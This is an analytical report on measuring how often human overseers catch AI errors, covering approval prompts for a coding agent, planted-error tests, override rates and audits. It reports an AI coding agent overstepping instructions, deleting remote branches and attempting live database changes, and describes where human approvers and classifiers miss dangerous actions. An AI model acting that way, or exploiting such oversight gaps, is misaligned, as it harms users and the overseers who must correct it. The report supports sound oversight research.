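overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

The catch rate affects overall accuracy only in proportion to how often the AI is wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet was wrong about 35% of the time, and even at that error rate, a small improvement on the 65% of cases it got right offset most of the lost corrections.

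The more often an AI is right, the less overall accuracy depends on whether people catch its errors. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and a new interface raises a, people's accuracy when the AI is right, from 95% to 97% but cuts c, their accuracy when it is wrong, from 60% to 10%. With these invented numbers, overall accuracy improves from 94.7% to 96.1%, while the misses in every 1,000 cases rise from four to nine. A company that looked only at accuracy would adopt the interface. In the running example, a developer who approved every prompt would be right 99.998% of the time and catch nothing.

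Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for success. Either people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than people alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the AI was reliable and the second when it was not. Both standards help decide whether to combine people with AI, but they use overall accuracy, and a human backstop claim also needs the catch rate.

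### The studies side by side

| Study | Participants | Task | Share of failures | Catch rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid professional testers | Approve a coding agent's commands | One dangerous prompt per session | 13.6% overall, about 5% after 50 or more prompts | Real product, but an artificial project with nothing to lose |
| Shi and colleagues, all tasks | 416 people recruited online, voting in threes | Judge facts, reasoning and AI behaviour | Sonnet wrong on 35% of items | 36.7% unaided, 20.6% with Sonnet's help | Test questions with no other work to do |
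| Shi and colleagues, detailed unsafe robot plans | 11 people unaided, more with help | Decide whether a household robot should refuse | Unsafe plans mixed with safe ones | 89.7% unaided, 81.2% and 84.9% with help | Written plans, no real robot |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 doctors and final-year students | Classify heart sounds | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% | 58% in the last block | Real recordings, but no patients or time pressure |
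| Yesil | Doctors in one children's emergency department | Check AI-drafted discharge summaries | 44 errors of two kinds in 58 drafts | 82% of unsupported additions, 27% of wrong abbreviations | Real patients and the AI's own errors |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Correct a student's mark | Every mark wrong | Not measured; about half of a too-low mark's error remained | Survey with no real student |
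| CU Boulder Today | Nearly 4,000 people | Judge the similarity of faces | Not measured | Not measured | Standard test, no real identification |

### What the overseer can see

The highest catch rate in the table comes from people with no special training. They saw a plan for a household robot that listed the objects and actions involved, and most adults know enough about homes to recognise a dangerous plan. They were also asked whether the robot should refuse, which hinted at the danger. A developer who sees an approval prompt in the middle of other work gets no such hint.

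The 89.7% comes from only 11 people's unaided answers on the robot tasks, so a few careful individuals could have raised it. People were also readier to refuse than Sonnet was, which may explain some of their success. On tasks with explicit objects and actions, they correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, but they also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted.

The discharge summaries suggest that catching an error also depends on having something to compare the draft with. A doctor who has just treated a child can notice a statement that does not fit the visit, but may have to check the original note to notice a wrongly expanded abbreviation. A hospital could help by displaying the note beside the draft, or by having software check abbreviations against an approved list.

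Showing people the AI's evidence can work better than showing them its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without its verdict. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* concludes from the same experiment that simply showing people an AI's output was often ineffective and that the form of the help matters.

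*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a successful case. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should first check that the paperwork meets the requirements. People given an AI assistant that supplied citations made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the legal time limit. They also worked 24% to 34% faster.

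Most of the improvement came from precision, the share of people's positive findings that were correct. Recall, the share of true cases that they found, did not appear to fall. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can help people check documents. But the defects were in the creditors' paperwork, not the AI's output, so the experiment does not measure how often people would catch the assistant's own mistakes.

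Letting people research an AI's answers does not always help them catch its mistakes. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked answers from an AI that they knew was usually right. After researching the answers online, they became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. One possible reason, suggested by the title, is that people look for pages that support the answer they already have, and an internet search will often find some.

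Evidence also helps less if the AI has already used all of it. Suppose a doctor and an AI both judge a patient from the same blurred scan. If the AI agrees with the doctor's first impression, she may feel more certain, although the blur could have misled them both. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) sets out a mathematical model of people who count shared evidence twice in this way. In the model, a stronger AI can lower accuracy when

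λ > 1 − β/2

Here λ is the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's, and β is the weight the person gives the AI, as a fraction of the weight an ideal reasoner would give it. In one dataset, where AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, people gave the AI 28.5% of the ideal weight. At that weight, the danger begins when the overlap exceeds about 0.86. If people gave the AI its full ideal weight, the danger would begin at 0.5, so people who trust the AI more are at risk over a wider range of tasks. This is a reason to give overseers information that the AI did not use, such as what the doctor with the blurred scan could learn by examining the patient.

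### Workload and repetition

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is the most direct sign here that repetition weakens checking. But the 11 unaided people in the robot test judged an average of about 175 tasks each, and their combined answers still caught most of the unsafe plans. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they had no coding to finish. They had to judge safety in every task, and they saw unsafe plans regularly. The number of decisions may matter less than how many are routine and what else the person is trying to do.

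More time is not always enough for people to catch errors either. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked but still missed 42% of the errors in the last block. Shi and colleagues found that even taking much longer did not consistently make people more accurate. By contrast, the people checking default judgments became both faster and more accurate, probably because the citations reduced the time they spent searching.

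None of the studies in the table compared similar people under light and heavy workloads, so the size of the effect of workload is uncertain. A company could measure it by randomly assigning developers to receive 10 or 100 approval prompts a day and including the same dangerous commands in both groups' prompts.

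## Testing reviewers with planted errors during real work

People often do better when they know someone is testing them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a US Centers for Disease Control study of clinical laboratories. Most of the laboratories got perfect scores on samples they knew were tests. When test samples arrived with fake paperwork among the normal work, the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower. They had given the announced samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly, or sent them to another laboratory.

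A company can run the same kind of disguised test on the people who check its AI. A tester plants known failures in real work and records whether the overseer stops them. The tester knows how many failures were planted, so they can calculate the catch rate. Ordinary records don't allow this because they leave out the failures that everyone missed. The overseer also works under the usual deadlines and interruptions, which a user study can only imitate.

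Most experiments on human oversight of AI use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. Airports, employers and forensic laboratories have more experience with planted tests.

### Planted images in airport X-rays

Real bombs turn up too rarely for an airport to judge its screeners by them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods.

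A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag. A planted weapon exists only on the screen, so missing it does not put a weapon on an aircraft.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners overall caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Planted images are therefore useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes over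 time, but the hit rate on them overstates how many real threats screeners would catch.

Unrealistic images may explain some of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged that 34% of planted images had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had added the weapon to a bag.

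### Covert tests at US checkpoints

In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got prohibited items past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials quoted in ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screeners who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

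Three successes in 70 is the catch rate for the whole checkpoint, not for the screeners alone. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told Congress that his office's covert tests covered the entire checkpoint, and that equipment and procedures had failed as well as people. A safety case needs this kind of end-to-end figure, but the company also has to record where each failure occurred so that it can fix the cause.

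The inspector general's office (DHS OIG, 2019) reported on another round of tests, at 20 airports, in September 2017. When ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The official figures are classified, and outsiders cannot tell whether the items were equally hard to find in both rounds, so the lower failure rate is weak evidence that screening had improved.

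The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees US airport screening, also had its local staff run covert tests. In 2015 a contractor repeated the tests and found that screeners did worse. TSA then sent teams from headquarters to check the local results. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared the two sets of results over three six-month periods and found that the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints in all three.

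Local testers had trouble keeping their tests secret. At one airport, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, saw the official in charge of testing at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told the auditors that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams bought some of the materials for their fake threats themselves, so the tests varied in difficulty.

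### Simulated phishing

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and count who falls for them. SC Media reports that Christian Dameff and his colleagues wanted to study this practice in a real workplace because earlier research was contradictory. Many of the earlier studies were laboratory tests in which, as Dameff described them, researchers tested graduate students, trained them and tested them again.

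In an eight-month randomised trial, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to over 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They concluded in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* that the training they tested had limited value. According to SC Media UK's *Research*, 56% of employees clicked on at least one malicious link and more than a quarter failed at least twice.

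Those two figures suggest that some employees were more vulnerable than others. If everyone had received all ten emails and been equally likely to click on each, and one click had not affected the next, at most about 18% would have clicked twice or more. But according to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), phishing records mix lasting differences between people with changes in their behaviour. Employers also tend to train those who have already clicked, so comparing trained with untrained staff can mislead.

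In a phishing test, an employee who does not click may have recognised the email or never opened it. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, therefore measured reports of suspicious emails as well as clicks and dangerous actions, such as entering a password. Anyone testing people who review an AI's work also has to decide in advance how to count a failure to respond. It is a miss if the AI goes ahead unless someone objects, but does no harm if the AI waits for approval.

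Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that giving people a lesson when they fell for a fake phishing email could make them more susceptible. However, employees' reports helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. A single report can protect everyone who faces the same threat, so reporting could also help when an AI repeats one mistake for many users.

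### Known answers in labelling and AI review

Companies that pay people to label data or moderate posts often mix in items whose correct answers they already know. A worker who gets too many wrong may need more training. These items are quick to score, but they may be easier than the rest of the work, because companies tend to choose cases on which experts agree.

The same selection affected a recent test of people checking AI output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score teaching videos, then showed them an AI's scores and reasons. They had changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors. They later excluded eight of these errors, either because the experts had not clearly agreed or because spotting them required knowledge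 outside the video.

Participants rated how much they agreed with each of the AI's scores. If one remaining error and one correct score were picked at random, participants would have agreed less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing. They could often tell the two apart, but the 77% is not a catch rate because it does not measure how many errors they would have rejected. More than a quarter of the scores in the study were planted errors. In real work, errors would probably be rarer and some would be ambiguous, so people might do worse.

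*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which AI models, rather than people, reviewed AI-written scientific code. The test contained 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most harmless changes, with one rejecting 40 of the 69. The researchers also checked why the chosen reviewer had rejected each defective change, and in 44 of 46 cases the reason was the planted defect. Human reviewers' reasons are worth checking too, because someone who rejects a dangerous change over its formatting may approve it once the formatting is fixed.

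*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends adding known-bad outputs to the items that people have to approve during live work. It also suggests replaying past near misses. Reviewers with plenty of time first establish the right answer, and testers then see how many of the same problems people catch at their normal workload. The difference shows how much reviewers miss because they are busy rather than because they lack knowledge.

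### Typical failures and worst cases

Testers can estimate the ordinary catch rate by planting errors like those the AI usually makes. They can also ask a red team, a group that tries to defeat a safeguard, to find failures that reviewers are likely to miss. TSA had a separate office for each purpose. One tested whether screeners followed standard procedures, and the other used intelligence about terrorists to look for weaknesses anywhere in the screening system.

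Tests run by a "red team" are not necessarily hard. ABC News called the 2015 testers red teams, but according to Techdirt's *TSA*, Roth said the people who conducted his office's tests had no special knowledge or training. A high failure rate against ordinary testers is more worrying than the same rate against experts.

Suppose a company runs both tests and gets these invented results:

| | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
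|---|---|---|---|
| Typical failures | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Red team's failures | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Both together | 250 | 190 | 76% |

The combined rate of 76% is not useful to the company because it depends on how many failures the red team planted. If the red team had planted 200 and the reviewers had caught the same share of them, the combined rate would have been 55%. Research on fingerprint examiners led to a similar conclusion. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* quotes a study that advised against seeking one error rate for the whole field and recommended separate rates for comparisons of different difficulty.

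The 90% can help predict how many ordinary failures will get through, provided the planted failures resemble real ones. This resemblance is hard to establish. Litvak acknowledged not knowing how the planted errors in that test of AI reviewers compared with those in real papers.

Even the 20% catch rate overstates how often reviewers would catch a determined opponent. Suppose the red team tried five methods ten times each, and the reviewers caught every attempt with one method and none with the other four. An opponent who discovered this would use one of those four and get through every time. The company should report the result for each method and treat every method that got past the reviewers as a weakness to fix. If the safety case covers only accidental failures, the red team's results may matter less, but the company still has to consider whether the AI could produce the same failures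 by accident.

### Planting an error without causing harm

The hospital with the AI-drafted discharge letters could use planted errors to test its claim that doctors correct at least 35 of every 40 dangerous doses. The testers should neither work on the wards they test nor report to the managers of those wards.

People who plant test cases need advice from someone who knows the work. When the Dutch police planted 21 test cases among 779 real ones in their firearms laboratory, examiners recognised three as planted because a single request included cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual.

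A pharmacist could take dangerous doses from the AI's past drafts and put them into letters for patients who might plausibly take the same medicines. A second pharmacist would confirm that each dose was dangerous for that patient.

Before planting errors, the testers need a reliable way to remove them. The hospital's software could hold every letter with a planted error, even after the doctor signs it. Once the doctor has signed or corrected the letter, a message explains the test and shows the AI's original draft, which the doctor reviews as usual. The message must appear whether or not the doctor catches the error, because a doctor who believes the dose is real may call the ward to stop a medicine. If the software fails, the letter must stay on hold. The testers should try all this on fictitious patients first, and check every day that no planted error remains in the records.

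Planted commands can be easier to make safe. Anthropic's study of Claude Code changed only the text of the prompt, so approving a planted command did no damage. Testers who cannot guarantee that they can withdraw an error in time should use a simulator.

Few people should know when a test is under way, but someone with the authority to stop it must always be available. TSA notifies the airport's security director and the local police. Its inspection office tests several checkpoints at the same time and then leaves, because screeners who have just been tested may tell their colleagues.

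How often to plant errors depends on how common real ones are. On a ward where 40 of every 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous dose, two planted errors per 1,000 would raise the number of dangerous drafts by only 5%. The company with the coding agent has 20 dangerous prompts a month among a million. If it planted one a month for each of its 1,000 developers, dangerous prompts would become 51 times as common.

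### Feedback and scores

After a test, TSA's testers meet the screeners and their supervisors to discuss what happened. For each failure, they record whether the screener did not know the procedure, performed it badly or did not consider it important enough. GAO found that some testers chose one of these causes by default after ruling out the other two. Before suggesting an explanation, the hospital's testers could ask doctors what they noticed and checked.

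Someone also has to act on the results. Between 2015 and September 2018, TSA's inspection office submitted nine weaknesses to the agency's process for fixing them. By the end of that period, the agency had not formally resolved any.

Scores for individuals need many more planted errors than scores for a group. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

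kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For example, if 100 planted images give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. On average, their screeners needed 214 planted images in six months to reach 0.8. At one planted prompt a month, a developer would take almost 18 years to see that many. The number needed would differ for developers, but most companies will be able to score only teams, not individuals.

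US law bars a screener who fails a covert test from performing that task until they complete remedial training. This may be reasonable when a miss could lead to deaths, but it also gives colleagues a reason to warn each other about tests. A company can reduce that incentive by not telling managers who failed and by offering help privately. It can also judge managers on the accuracy of their tests rather than on high scores. In 2018, TSA began assessing its airport security directors partly on whether detection rates in local tests were close to those in tests by headquarters teams.

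### How planting changes the work

Planted errors make failures more common, which tends to make people more alert because of the prevalence effect. A catch rate measured during a month of heavy planting may therefore not hold once planting stops. The company could plant errors so rarely that they hardly change what people expect, but collecting enough results would then take longer. Or it could keep planting permanently and make this a condition of the safety case. Airports similarly use planted images partly to keep screeners alert. To find out how much planting affects catch rates, the company could plant errors at different rates for different teams and compare the results.

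Permanent planting also has a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted. A developer could likewise start treating every alarming command as a test. Reviewers should therefore respond to a suspected test as they would to a real failure.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the hit rate rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same planted images before. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more, especially the easy ones, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Testers can also ask reviewers which items they recognised as planted, and report the catch rate with and without those items.

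### Consent and the Linux dispute

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent faulty patches to developers of the Linux operating system to test their review process. The researchers used false identities, according to a timeline quoted by Machek (2021) on the developers' mailing list. When the project became a public dispute in 2021, Linux developers had to re-examine the university's earlier contributions. They found that none of the deliberately faulty patches had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

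The test was objectionable even though it did no lasting damage, because the reviewers had not agreed to take part and lost time and trust as a result. The researchers' department apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the Technical Advisory Board recommended, among other measures, that the university review patches internally before submitting them and that a guide to good practice be written for researchers.

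An employer has more authority than a stranger to test its staff, but secret tests can still damage trust. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) cites research linking phishing tests to mistrust, fatigue and friction with employees.

Forensic laboratories have a workable compromise. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced its testing programme publicly, but its analysts do not know which cases are tests. A company could likewise tell reviewers that it will occasionally plant errors, explain how it will use the results, and let them raise objections before it begins. The announcement may make people more careful for a while, so the testers should wait several weeks before they start counting results. They can also vary the timing and content of the planted errors. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, employees received test emails at random times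 and never saw the same template twice.

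## What override rates and other field records show

Planted errors take work to prepare, and many companies instead rely on records they already have. The override rate is the easiest to collect, but it depends on how often the AI errs and how much of its good work people reject, as well as how many errors they catch.

### Why an override rate is not a catch rate

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, meaning the share of acceptable outputs that people override. Then

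override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The first term is the errors that people catch, and the second is their false alarms. A company normally knows only the sum.

Suppose a travel company's AI drafts 10,000 replies to customers in a month, and its staff reject or correct 300 of them. If the AI made 100 errors, the staff may have caught all 100 and raised 200 false alarms, or caught none and raised 300 false alarms, so the catch rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the AI made 1,000 errors, the staff cannot have caught more than 300, so the catch rate is at most 30%.

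In general, the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. An override rate can therefore refute a human backstop claim when the AI makes many errors, but it can't confirm one.

When failures are rare, the override rate is almost the same whether or not people catch them. In the coding agent example, with 20 dangerous prompts in a million and false alarms on 1% of the rest, the override rate would be 1.0019% if developers caught 19 of the 20 and 1.0000% if they caught none.

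Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably had fewer mistakes to correct, but they may also have been watching less closely.

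### Auditing the replies people accepted

To calculate a catch rate, the travel company has to count the misses, and these are among the replies that its staff accepted. It asks experienced employees to examine all 300 overrides, and they judge 150 of them correct. They then check a random sample of 500 from the 9,700 accepted replies and find 5 errors. That is 1%, which implies about 97 misses among the 9,700. The estimated catch rate is

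150 / (150 + 97) = 61%

The audit also gives the other quantities in the formula. The AI made about 247 errors, a rate of 2.5%, and staff overrode about 1.5% of the acceptable replies.

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among accepted replies runs from about 0.33% to 2.3%, or 32 to 225 misses, so the catch rate could be from about 40% to 83%. If a check of 2,000 accepted replies found the same share of errors, the range would narrow to roughly 50% to 72%.

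The calculation also assumes that the auditors find every error in their sample. If they find only 80%, the company has about 121 misses and the catch rate is about 55%. The company can estimate what share of errors its auditors overlook by planting known errors in the sample. It should also mix accepted and overridden replies in their original form, so the auditors don't know what the first reviewer decided.

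A random audit doesn't work for the coding agent. Even if developers approved all 20 dangerous actions in a month, a sample of 500 approvals would have only about a 1% chance of including one. The company could instead use software to find every approved command that deletes data, publishes files or changes access rights, and have people check them all. This would uncover most misses of those kinds, but few of any other kind. If auditors checked 3,000 of the remaining approvals and found nothing dangerous, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about 1,000 dangerous approvals a month. The company could therefore use the audit to support a catch rate only for the kinds of command the software looks for.

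### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, an override rate of 7%. By August 2026 the override rate had fallen to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer unwanted actions. The users and their settings had also changed.

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. But careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so Anthropic's study of paid testers is much better evidence for this claim than the approval rate.

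Users are more willing to refuse plans, rejecting 39% of them, but a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a failure. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. If users stayed in that mode and those sessions contained a quarter of all dangerous actions, the approval step could catch at most 75% of dangerous actions.

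According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets these changes as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

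That is plausible, but most of the interruptions may have been unrelated to danger. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, which could include some caught failures. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users at the start.

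Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can intervene when it matters, rather than require them to approve every action. This is a reasonable standard, but an interruption rate does not show whether a company meets it, because the rate also counts late and unnecessary interruptions.

The same problem affects records of software checks. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. To know that, someone would have to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous and the allowed ones were safe.

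### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have studied override rates for more than two decades. Prescribing software warns a doctor when, for example, a new drug could interact with one the patient already takes, and the doctor can follow the warning or override it. The warning is the software's output, so the formula counts overriding a useless warning as a catch and overriding a correct one as a false alarm, which is usually the dangerous mistake in this setting.

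Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, report a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. High override rates could mean that doctors habitually ignore safety warnings, or that most of the warnings are useless. Either could be true in a particular hospital, because O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

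Two kinds of alert can have the same override rate and very different results. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, including one of outpatient care with these results:

| | Drug allergy alerts | Kidney function alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 92% | 12% |
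| Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts | about 62 | about 686 |

The last row follows from the other two. Doctors wrongly rejected about 11 times as many of the kidney alerts.

Whether an override was appropriate is a judgement. The studies used criteria that experts had agreed, and they often accepted reasons such as "will monitor", which a doctor can choose from a menu without then monitoring the patient. Only five of the 44 studies collected by O'Sullivan and colleagues examined what happened to patients.

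An audit's sample can also be unrepresentative. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers checked 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Prescribers who override less often may choose more carefully which alerts to reject. An audit of overrides alone also can't show how often people followed a bad warning.

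Even correct overrides can do harm over time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alerts can make overriding a habit and lead clinicians to overlook the alerts that matter.

### Time spent and evidence opened

Review times can show that people are approving decisions without really checking them. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to flag claims where the treatment was not on an approved list for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

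At that speed, 300,000 decisions take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but it did not explain how the doctors had examined them. Patients sued the company in July 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. In August 2026, both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed]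 Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that arguments about class certification continue until March 2027.

A short decision time is stronger evidence that someone didn't read the material than a long one is that they did. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a developer who takes ten minutes to approve a command may have been away from their desk. Averages can mislead for the same reason. If nine developers each approve in one second and the tenth takes five minutes, the average is about 31 seconds. A company should instead track the share of decisions made faster than anyone could read the material.

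Logs can also record whether a reviewer opened the evidence, such as the patient's file or the full list of changes in a piece of code. If the evidence was necessary and the reviewer never opened it, the review cannot have been adequate. However, a reviewer can open a file without reading it, and some reviewers already know what it contains. Once managers score reviewers on these records, reviewers have a reason to open every file and leave it on screen long enough to seem to have read it.

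### Comparing reviewers and reviewing twice

Large differences in override rates between reviewers can mean that some are careless or that nobody has agreed on a standard, but they can also mean that the reviewers do different work. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, emergency doctors overrode 4% of warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs, while rheumatologists overrode 57%.

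The patients' histories may explain much of this gap. When a patient had taken such a painkiller before, doctors overrode 60% of the warnings, compared with about 4% when the patient had not. Rheumatologists may see more patients who already take these drugs. The emergency figure is also based on only 75 warnings. To compare reviewers fairly, a company has to assign cases at random or give the same cases to several reviewers.

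A second reviewer can find errors that the first one missed. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, so about 2.5% of the reviewed overrides led to an accepted recommendation.

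The low figure probably means that many of the warnings were unnecessary. The software searched too broadly and did not use facts about individual patients, and a single combination of blood thinners triggered almost half the warnings. But the pharmacists knew that a prescriber had already overridden each warning, which may have made them less willing to object. For a second review to be independent, the reviewer should see the case without the first decision. Even then, two people with the same training may miss the same errors, and their agreement would make both seem more accurate than they are.

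### Incidents and near misses

After something goes wrong, investigators can check whether a person approved the action that caused it. They also need to know whether the person was prompted and what they saw, because an action that ran under automatic approval points to a different problem from one that a developer misread. Each incident traced to a person's approval is a confirmed miss, but calculating a catch rate also requires a count of the catches.

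Anthropic has published a comparison of the harm that got through in Claude Code under manual approval and in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how harmful the actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

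This confirms that serious harm gets past people who approve actions by hand. It is weaker evidence than the testers' study that auto mode is safer. The percentages apply to flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, for example, the two modes would have had similar rates of harm per session. Users also choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do so because their work is more sensitive.

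Many failures go unnoticed. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a denial from its batch system. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. A company that used successful appeals to count its errors would miss the wrongful denials that patients never appealed.

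Field records also include near misses, which are failures that somebody stopped. Anthropic's internal incident log includes Claude deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction and attempting changes to a live database. The company also collected 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions, from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged later. In a test on these cases, Anthropic's automatic classifier missed 17%.

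Reported near misses are useful for designing tests and learning what made a reviewer suspicious. Their number is a poor measure of safety because it rises both when the AI gets worse and when people get better at reporting. A company that sets a target of fewer near misses may only lead its staff to stop reporting them.

### When to reopen the claim

Test results apply to the model, screen, workload and people in the test. A company therefore needs to decide in advance which changes will reopen the claim. Suppose the travel company has ten reviewers who each check about 50 replies a day, and that its safety case assumes errors in about 1% of accepted replies. A plan might look like this, with invented thresholds:

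| Record | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any new version | Test reviewers on the new model's errors before it takes over the work |
| Interface | Any change in what reviewers see or click | Repeat the test with the new screen |
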